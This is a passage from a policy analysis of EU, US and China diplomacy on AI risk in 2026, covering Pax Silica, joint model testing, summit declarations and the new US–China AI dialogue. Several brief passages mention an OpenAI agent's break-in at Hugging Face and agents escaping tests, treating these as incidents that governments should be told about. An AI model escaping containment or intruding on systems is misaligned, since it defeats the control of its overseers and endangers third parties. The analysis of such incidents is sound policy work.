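| Sensitive technologies | Mentioned but not defined | Software, materials and know-how, plus the parts and means needed to produce them |
| Critical infrastructure | Mentioned but not defined | Ports, transport, communications, energy and digital platforms, among others |
| Follow-up | No set bodies | Five working groups |
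| The EU's position in early December 2026 | Member since June | No announced signature |

The new categories cover a very large part of a modern economy. According to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Euronews and the Financial Times, some EU countries wanted clearer and more objective criteria. They feared that Washington could otherwise decide for itself what was sensitive and then expect its partners to restrict it.

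Europeans had in mind a recent case in which American security policy could have divided the EU's single market, even under a president friendlier to Brussels than Trump. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into groups with different access to American AI chips. Only ten of the 27 EU members were in the most favoured group, so a company could have bought chips freely for a data centre in Germany but faced limits across the border in Poland. Trump's officials withdrew the rules before they took effect.

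The Trump administration wanted the declaration to say "superintelligence", which usually means an AI far more capable than any human, where Europeans would have written "artificial intelligence". The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the two terms to mean the same thing. EU law attaches duties to defined terms such as "AI system", and a second, undefined term in an international text could have caused confusion about what those duties covered. The final version has a footnote saying that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

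The footnote solved the lawyers' problem, but it is not encouraging for talks about risk. American and European officials had once written a shared glossary of AI terms, but now they needed a footnote to agree on what to call the subject. If negotiators ever want to set a limit on machines that really are more capable than people, they will have to use another word or explain which meaning they intend.

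The concern about regulatory autonomy is better founded than it was in June. One of the five working groups will deal with innovation policy, and Washington wants to use Pax Silica to promote more innovation-friendly regulation, 观察者网 reports. American officials could use the group to press for changes to the AI Act at every meeting. EU officials could also use the meetings to explain what the act requires of frontier developers, which they have had no regular chance to do since the Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting. The working group on technology security and resilience might be a better place for that conversation.

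Ten countries signed on 15 November: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). EU governments did not authorise the Commission to negotiate until 11 November, and had not given it authority to sign in time. Because the Commission first needs the agreement of 27 governments, it cannot decide as quickly as a single government can.

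American officials expected the Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign later that week. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) also reported that the three countries were expected to follow within days. No report of an EU signature seems to have appeared by early December. The EU had helped to shape the text, since the footnote matches its request, but had not endorsed it. The delay could be purely procedural, although the dispute over definitions gave the more sceptical governments a reason not to hurry.

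### The price in Beijing

Pax Silica is good evidence that Washington will work with Brussels despite the EU's digital laws. Helberg admitted the EU to the pact during the disputes over speech and digital taxes. American officials seem able to treat the EU as a regulatory opponent and a supply-chain partner in the same month.

But Washington has clearer reasons to want Europe's machines, industry and market than its judgement about dangerous models. The EU could be a valued member of Pax Silica without Washington consulting the AI Office about new models. Membership hasn't given the EU much protection either. Five months after it agreed to coordinate against overcapacity, the US Trade Representative accused it of contributing to overcapacity.

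Membership probably hurts the EU's relations with China. Neither declaration names China, but few people doubt that the signatories have it in mind. The Atlantic Council describes the aim as competing with China on AI supply chains, and Helberg talks about opponents in a race. On 16 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the San Francisco signing by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to "closed and exclusive" circles drawn along ideological lines, 观察者网 reports. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, had warned in June that joining could expose Europe to American restrictions that apply outside the US, according to Tao.

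The conflict would have practical effects if the EU signed the San Francisco Declaration. European officials could then join a working group on keeping sensitive technology from China while trying to persuade Chinese officials to accept a limit on frontier models. China would have reason to suspect that any European request for technical information was meant to help restrict its access to technology. The EU would also have less to offer, because it would struggle to promise China easier access to European chipmaking machinery while coordinating its export controls with Washington.

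There are already slight signs of distance between the EU and China. As of 23 October, the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China is promoting, according to EconoTimes. This might mean that Beijing does not want the EU to join, or only that it has not sent such invitations or expects the EU to decline. Relations were also poor before June because of the trade deficit and European restrictions on Chinese technology, so Pax Silica cannot be the only cause.

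Singapore and Qatar make it hard to argue that joining the pact disqualifies a country as a broker. Singapore signed at the launch and again in San Francisco, yet Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited it as a country that had helped Americans and Chinese understand each other on cybersecurity. Qatar, also a member, specialises in mediating between the United States and its adversaries. Neither country has a trade dispute with China on the scale of Europe's or makes the machines that China most wants to buy. Those differences probably matter more to Beijing than a signature on a non-binding text.

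## AI summits and contacts between testing institutes

American and European officials still discuss AI risk away from their public disputes, mostly in a network of government testing bodies. The public record of these contacts is thin, consisting mainly of press releases, reports on joint tests and one technical guide. These documents show which governments belong to the network but seldom whether anyone shared sensitive information.

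Even so, these contacts help identify what the United States objects to when it stays out of an international effort on AI. It might object to working with the EU, to any rule agreed by many governments, or to discussing AI risk.

### The testing network drops "safety"

In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the US government had first convened in 2024. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and does not mention American pressure.

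Even so, the United States probably influenced the change. CAISI hosted the meeting and had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. But Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, so the Americans were probably not forcing the change on unwilling partners.

In February 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explained why the United States still took part. Its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that CAISI wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The Americans apparently stayed because they could shape the results.

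The new purpose is narrower but may suit a divided membership, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills without agreeing on how much skill is too dangerous or how regulators should respond.

### Joint tests and a common guide

The AI Office has been an active member of the network, which ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025 and published the results of a third in July 2025. The third test examined agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The AI Office, Britain and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

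*International joint testing exercise*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the method. The three teams ran two open models as agents on the same hacking exercises under the same conditions, with ten attempts at each task. Each team then varied settings such as the instructions, the tools or the amount of text the agents could process. Doubling that amount produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the results may have understated their abilities.

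In separate tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the members used AI models to grade the agents' behaviour. The two grading models disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Two governments that tested the same agent with different graders could therefore reach different conclusions about its safety. Finding such problems in advance would help governments that want to settle a dispute about a model.

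The United States is the only one of the ten members not listed as a participant in the third test. UK AISI does not explain why. Lutnick had given CAISI new instructions the month before, so reorganisation may be as good an explanation as reluctance. No joint test involving both CAISI and the AI Office seems to have been made public since.

But they have contributed to the same guidance. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide builds mainly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. It explains, for example, that testers must try to draw out a model's best performance because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

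A guide issued in the name of a network to which the United States belongs cites the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in a footnote, although the US Mission to the EU had opposed adopting the code fifteen months earlier. The chapter requires evaluators to show that their results are valid and reproducible. The footnote does not mean that Washington now accepts the code.

The guide leaves out most of the tests that would matter in a crisis, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members will focus particularly on agents next. It lists the United States as a member but does not say which governments attended in Seoul.

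### The thin record between CAISI and the AI Office

CAISI and the AI Office do not appear to have published a separate agreement, and there is little public evidence of the technical dialogue they opened in 2024. They may still talk often, since officials have little reason to announce routine calls. But outsiders cannot tell whether the two bodies have exchanged results on an unreleased model, which would be a much better sign of trust than a shared guide.

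Two think tanks, Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels, also hold regular private discussions between outside experts and senior officials from seven governments, including the United States and the EU. Participants in the July 2026 session discussed incident reporting and the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). These meetings keep participants in contact but cannot bind their governments.

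CAISI may also be becoming a less useful contact. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that in May 2026 it had a new director, Chris Fall, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. By 9 November it had no head, was publishing no reports and had moved closer to the White House, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), which uses a newer form of its name. Critics feared it would soften its warnings to suit the technology industry.

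In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. According to Brookings, the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gave NIST only a consultative role. The AI Office has no obvious working relationship with the three agencies in charge on testing models.

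### Kratsios and the New Delhi declaration

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the US delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The delegation also included Jacob Helberg, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and said that a focus on safety and speculative risks protected established companies and shut out developing countries. He offered governments American technology that they could run under their own control.

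Kratsios did not mention the EU. His remark about regulatory regimes that sacrifice innovation for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats" could have been aimed at Brussels, but his argument applied equally to the UN. His examples of "risk-focused obsessions" were climate and equity, not biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

The official text of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists the United States among its endorsers, along with the EU and China. Before the declaration came out, Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, had reported that the United States would apparently not endorse it, which proved wrong. Henna Virkkunen endorsed it for the EU, according to the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026).

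The declaration places few demands on its signatories. It supports wider access to AI, "industry-led voluntary measures" on security and a voluntary collection of testing tools and benchmarks. It does not contain the word "safety" or call for tests before a model's release. It also does not mention the UN, whose inclusion in the Paris statement a year earlier was reportedly one of the American objections to that text.

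The Commission presented its endorsement as a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance", which Kratsios had rejected. Both sides could sign because the text did not oblige either to do anything. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules. This is a fair reading, but an endorsement that required no action is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate on dangerous models.

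### The International AI Safety Report

The United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on advanced AI and its risks that contained no binding rules. The report came out about two weeks before the summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and some 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain, China and the EU. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed that the United States had not backed it.

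The Commerce Department had publicly backed the first edition. Bengio said the United States commented on drafts of the second but declined to support the final version. It gave no public reason. It may have disliked the findings, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since it had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

Brussels and Beijing supported the report's account of the risks, but Washington had not accepted it. This is some of the best evidence that the American refusal extends beyond rules. A European broker could use the report in talks with China, but would need to persuade the Americans to accept both the science and any limit based on it.

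### Geneva, Shanghai and the September appeal

The UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States had spoken against the project at the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025. According to Brookings, the United States still took part in Geneva, but only at working level.

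In a statement for the EU and its member states, published by the EEAS, Roberto Viola insisted that the UN's new scientific panel on AI must work free of outside pressure. He also said recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information in time and preparing across borders. He named no country, but the unannounced American ban on Anthropic's models had ended only days before.

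In the UN's consultations, governments gave first priority to help with building AI capacity, rather than to the risks that concerned the EU. Nearly every other group put safety first.

China appealed to the governments that wanted capacity. At a conference in Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to create WAICO. Experts at the Brookings discussion noted that no Western countries had joined and described WAICO as more of a public relations exercise than a source of clear commitments. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that China also supports UN leadership on AI governance. The EU is closer to China than to the United States on that point, although at Evian von der Leyen had just sought a stronger partnership with Washington.

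But China's support for the UN did not mean it would accept strict rules. On 22 September the Dutch government published an appeal by leaders and ministers from 21 countries, joined by von der Leyen. They called for mandatory tests before a model's release, enough access for outside experts to judge the risks, and sharing of serious incident reports between governments. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that could check compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed danger levels.

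The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France's absence weakened von der Leyen's claim to speak for Europe on the subject. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement himself.

| Initiative | United States | EU | China |
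|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Member | Member | Not a member |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Declined to back it | Backed it | Backed it |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed it | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| September 2026 appeal for mandatory tests | Did not sign | The Commission signed | Did not sign |

### What Washington is refusing

There is strong evidence that the administration refuses binding multilateral rules. Kratsios stated this as policy, and the administration has mostly acted accordingly. It joins voluntary or technical international efforts, but its rejection of the safety report shows that it may refuse even a voluntary one.

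American conduct at home is much harder to reconcile with a refusal to deal with AI risk at all. Besides CAISI's evaluations and the ban on Anthropic's models, the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Uuk reports that Trump has nevertheless dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". European officials would therefore probably get further by presenting an escaped agent as a cybersecurity problem than as an early sign of humans losing control of AI.

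There is little evidence that Washington refuses to cooperate with the EU in particular. It works with the EU in the testing network, and it has created obstacles for Britain too. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House seems to want control over American technology, whichever foreign government wants to examine it.

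The administration soon dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give Britain's institute early access without defying the White House. It is unclear whether they may give the AI Office the same access. Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can also fine them.

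## The US–China AI talks of 2026 and Europe's absence from them

In 2026 the United States and China resumed direct talks about the dangers of AI. By late November they had agreed on a dialogue and an emergency channel, and the American treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No third party appears to have helped them, so Europe's hopes of acting as a broker depend on whether they still need outside help.

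### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that officials would discuss the risks of frontier models and tensions over competition to develop them. These would be the first such talks under Trump, as the 2024 Geneva meeting took place under Biden. On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

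Analysts did not expect much from Xi's visit to Washington that week. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a set of comments from the Washington think tank CEPA, Kevin Allison predicted "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks", which is almost exactly what the two governments produced.

The White House announced the result on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same commitments. In these passages, neither government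 explained who would answer a call, how quickly one side must warn the other or what counts as an incident.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That slightly understates the result, since the two countries do not seem to have had a channel for AI incidents before. But the agreement required little of either side. Björn Jerdén of the Swedish National China Centre calls it progress in cooperation and notes that Washington announced no easing of its export controls (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026, *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0*).

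The two presidents met again on 19 November at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

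| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Written | Written |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written | Written |
| Another exchange | Written: "by November" | Written: "in November" |
| Joint prevention of misuse | Not part of the written commitments on AI | Xi proposed it, and his foreign minister later said both leaders had agreed |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said so | A general call to keep AI under human control |
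| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said so on television | No written statement after the talks |

Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi then presented this as something the leaders had agreed.

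Bessent's account of the military understanding does not settle which decisions require human involvement or what that involvement means. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". Under the narrowest version, a general could approve an operation and leave the choice of each target to software. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers a soldier who has ten seconds to veto a machine's choice. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

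Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer commitment when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments wrote in their accounts of the meeting that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover much more, but he described it in a television interview, which would be hard for China to hold Washington to and does not commit China to anything.

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as that exchange, or officials may have met separately without announcing it.

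### How far Washington has changed its mind

In Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Nineteen months later, his government agreed in writing to discuss the risks of AI with China. This changes what American officials will put on an agenda, but less than the name of the new dialogue suggests.

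The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump introduced the term "super intelligence" because he disliked the word "AI", and his officials now use it for the technology in general, so the name is not evidence that Washington has started to worry about machines more intelligent than people. The White House said he and Xi had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

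Trump seems to have changed his mind least. Lewis and colleagues recall that in mid-September he dismissed calls to slow AI development and said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns. Mills reports that during Xi's visit Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, contrasts Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of any threat to humanity.

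American officials have given only partial reasons for talking to China about risk. Bessent came closest to an explanation after Shenzhen, when he said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". So he was worried about AI in hostile hands, which is close to what Vance said about adversaries in Paris, and about a machine starting a war. The second worry is new, and it concerns human control, though only of weapons.

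According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say that Washington asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The timing weakens this explanation, since Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May.

The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July also came too late to have started the talks, though it may have made them more urgent. Anthropic's disclosure in April that its Mythos model was very good at hacking fits the timing better. It would also explain why American officials talk so much about cyberattacks, but no official seems to have confirmed the connection.

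The new dialogue shows that Washington is willing to discuss AI risk with its main rival. Vance's Paris speech had left open the possibility that it would not discuss the subject with anyone, in which case Europe would have lost nothing that others could gain. But a bilateral meeting is not necessarily a snub to Europe. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models and have good reason to talk alone, and no American ally seems to have taken part.

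### What is known about the EU's part

The public record does not establish whether the EU asked for a role in the talks. Von der Leyen set out her plans for AI eight days before Trump received Xi, and the European Commission's list of her initiatives included no such request.

It is also unclear whether either government briefed Brussels before or after the summits, or asked the AI Office for technical advice. Diplomats normally keep such briefings private, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none took place. European officials had chances to ask for briefings when an EU delegation visited the United States in July to plan a technology dialogue, and when Virkkunen met American officials at the G20 meeting in North Carolina in September.

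The economist Alicia García Herrero makes the bluntest case that Europe was shut out. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), she argues that neither the United States nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world is not part of their conversation. She places Europe in the "N-2" group, which is every country except those two. She fears that the two powers will manage incidents between themselves and each lead a club of other countries, while Brussels regulates products it does not make and European rules become "a customs regime for other people's technology".

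García Herrero attributes Europe's absence from the talks to its lag behind the leaders in computing power and frontier models. She does not mention the quarrels over speech or digital taxes. She says the AI Act already provides for the tools a slowdown would require, namely model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds, but complains that neither Washington nor Beijing is willing to use them.

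Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface is more hopeful. She told Soares and Jahangir that by inviting the laboratories to discuss the pace of development, Europe was claiming a role in governing frontier risks. But she warned that people who work with the best models get better at testing them, so an institution that falls behind will find it harder to catch up.

The CEPA fellows disagree about how much there is to mediate. Emily Otto sees common ground in the problem of control, since neither government would want an AI that keeps improving itself in a direction nobody intended. Allison thinks the two sides mean different things by risk, because Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum sees little appetite for cooperation on cybersecurity and says that a mid-2010s deal to stop hacking each other is "pretty much gone". A broker with technical skill could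 be useful if Otto is right, but would help much less with the problems that Allison and Rostoum describe.

### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

On 16 September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would "invite the main frontier labs" to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to pace frontier AI development (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She gave no date and named no companies, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026).

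The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had published an essay four days earlier. Amodei urged rival laboratories to do the following:

- improve their models more slowly
- let outside evaluators work inside the companies
- ask Washington for an exemption from antitrust law, so that they could coordinate legally.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

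Von der Leyen relied heavily on the executives' authority. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. This was an odd argument for a regulator, since leading companies may also profit from a slowdown that preserves their lead. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after working with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

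The slogan was an even worse choice for anyone hoping to act as a broker. As García Herrero explains, Amodei's essay combined pacing with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The aim was to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the Global Times called it a Cold War playbook.

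Von der Leyen did not have to adopt the export controls along with the slogan. But Chinese officials had reason to interpret the slogan as a plan to hold China back, and García Herrero argues that China would gain little from a slowdown. China is catching up in AI models and adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. Trump did not want a slowdown either. Von der Leyen, who was addressing the companies, was therefore offering to help with a policy that neither government had accepted.

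Her other proposal, closer work with Canada, Britain and similar partners on testing and early warning, has better prospects. Von der Leyen began the speech by greeting the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and the Commission plans to let Canada become the EU's first associate member and to form a technology alliance with it. Shared tests would be useful even if Washington and Beijing ignored them. But they would not make the EU a go-between, since all the partners she named are American allies and Britain is proposing its own international compact.

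### The Dublin summit

EU leaders had an opportunity to agree on a position at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November, six days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AI was high on the agenda. But the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had met Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the day before the summit. The EU leaders spent much of their meeting discussing how to form a team for peace negotiations and speak with one voice, according to the Global Times.

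The Global Times exaggerates when it claims that EU leaders had to put AI aside. Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026) reports that they discussed both industry and risk with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become one of the technology's best-known critics. Von der Leyen also spoke of plans for €30 billion to build seven AI gigafactories. The Global Times says Europe needs at least €500 billion but does not show how it reached that figure.

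The newspaper adds that the summit ended without a concluding document. Informal meetings of EU leaders often do, so this is not in itself a sign of failure, but it left the EU with no joint text from Dublin on what it wanted from the US–China talks. American diplomacy over Ukraine was partly responsible. On both Ukraine and AI, Europeans worried that larger powers would settle a matter of great importance to them in private, and they dealt with Ukraine, the more urgent matter, first.

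### What an outsider could still add

So far the two powers have promised in writing only to talk, and nobody needs an inspector for that. **Verification** would matter if they agreed to limit the training of new models. Inspectors would then have to measure how much computing each side was doing. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity:

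100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

Such a data centre could train a model to the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk in a few days. Monthly inspections would miss this, so the two sides would need permanent meters or some other continuous check. Bessent's military principle would be harder to verify, because a software update could remove human control of a weapon after the inspector had left.

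The AI Act does not let the Commission inspect data centres in Texas or Guizhou, so European inspectors would need permission from the American and Chinese governments. Hostility to EU law would make American consent less likely, since the Commission also fines Google. But in September the White House was briefly unwilling to let even Britain's institute test new American models before US officials had reviewed them, and repealing the DMA would not remove that reluctance. China would also object to inspectors from a member of Pax Silica.

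**Defining an incident** is a more promising task, because the new channel already needs a definition. Officials will have to decide whether to call when an agent escapes from a test, when criminals use a model to attack a hospital, or only when a military system malfunctions. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
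- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a useful start, but the EU wrote it for companies reporting harm after the fact. An agent that escaped without doing damage might not qualify. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it gives companies up to five days to report one. A government facing a spreading attack would need to know within hours. The fundamental rights category would probably interest neither Washington nor Beijing.

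American hostility to EU law need not block this kind of help. The testing network that includes the United States has already cited the Code of Practice in its evaluation guide. American officials can evidently use European technical work when nobody asks them to accept the law behind it. A short draft from European engineers would have a better chance than a proposal to extend the AI Act's definitions worldwide.

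The United States and China currently have little need for a neutral venue. Their leaders have met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen this year and plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Such a venue, or an intermediary, becomes valuable when relations break down. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and an AI hotline could fail in the same way.

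The EU would be an awkward host for US–China AI talks because it is allied with the United States and in a trade dispute with China. American anger about its digital rules would hardly keep US officials away, since Lutnick and Greer went to Brussels in November 2025 to complain about them. Geneva and Singapore would be more natural choices. Geneva has already hosted one round of AI talks, and Singapore has experience helping the two sides understand each other on cybersecurity.

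Europe's best argument for a role may be the interests of third countries. A channel between Washington and Beijing does not help a third country where an escaped agent or a stolen model causes damage. The EU could collect warnings from its 27 members and from partners such as Canada, pass them to both governments, and ask for warnings in return. The AI Office already receives reports of serious incidents from AI companies.

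American policy is an obstacle here. Washington rejects global governance of AI whoever proposes it, and García Herrero writes that a call for control of frontier models, which eight EU member states backed at the UN, "fell on deaf ears" at the Trump–Xi summit. The dispute over EU law would make this harder. If an American company believed that its report to the AI Office might reach Beijing, it would tell the office as little as it could, and members of Congress who already suspect Brussels of working against American companies would have much stronger grounds for complaint. The EU would therefore have to remove the model's technical details from any warning it passed on, and say only what had happened and how to stop it.

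## Whether hostility to regulation explains Europe's position

By late 2026 the EU was in open dispute with Washington over its digital laws and had no known part in the US–China talks on AI. If the dispute caused the EU's absence, officials should have talked less about AI risk after each quarrel over a law, European concessions should have improved relations, and countries with lighter AI rules should have fared better than the EU.

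### The eight cases compared

| Case | Law Washington attacked | What Washington did | How Brussels responded | Talks about AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance's speeches, February 2025 | The DSA and GDPR by name, AI rules in general | Criticism, and a refusal to sign the Paris statement | Defended the AI Act and promised less red tape | Washington played down safety with everyone |
| The AI Act, from April 2025 | The Code of Practice and the AI Act | A letter and public complaints | Kept the duties for frontier models, delayed others | No known loss of contact |
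| Online speech | The DSA | Subpoenas, lobbying, five visa bans | Fined X and investigated Grok | No meeting known to have been cancelled |
| Trade | The DMA, digital taxes, sometimes the DSA | Tariff threats, no relief on steel | Made a trade deal but kept fining Google | No known link to concessions |
| Anthropic export ban, June 2026 | None | Cut off all foreign users | Asked for access and partnership | No warning to the EU or other allies |
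| Pax Silica | None directly | Admitted the EU after six months | Joined, then sought clearer terms for the San Francisco text | Barely part of the pact |
| Summits and testing | Global rules, not EU law | Rejected the safety report, stayed in the testing network | Supported both | A joint guide, but few signs of shared test results |
| US–China talks, 2026 | None | Dealt with Beijing directly | No known request for a role | No American ally took part |

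American officials attacked a European law in four of these cases, and the AI Act was the main target in only one. They hardly mentioned EU law in the cases most directly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The penalties were even more lopsided. The administration barred five people from the country over online speech, and kept 50 per cent tariffs on European steel while demanding softer enforcement of competition rules. It responded to the AI Act with one known letter and some speeches.

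The AI Act may have escaped American punishment only because its fines are so new, and it is beginning to overlap with the DSA. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the EU is now enforcing the DSA against ChatGPT, so the dispute over speech also involves OpenAI, one of the labs that the AI Office most needs to hear from.

Contact between officials did not rise and fall closely with the quarrels. The Trade and Technology Council last met in 2024, before any of the quarrels began. In late June 2026, Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs over digital services taxes, even though the EU had made a concession the day before by ratifying a trade deal (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Within about a week, an EU delegation was nevertheless in the United States planning a dialogue that would cover frontier models. Outsiders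 cannot tell how frank the officials were in their talks.

### Four rival explanations

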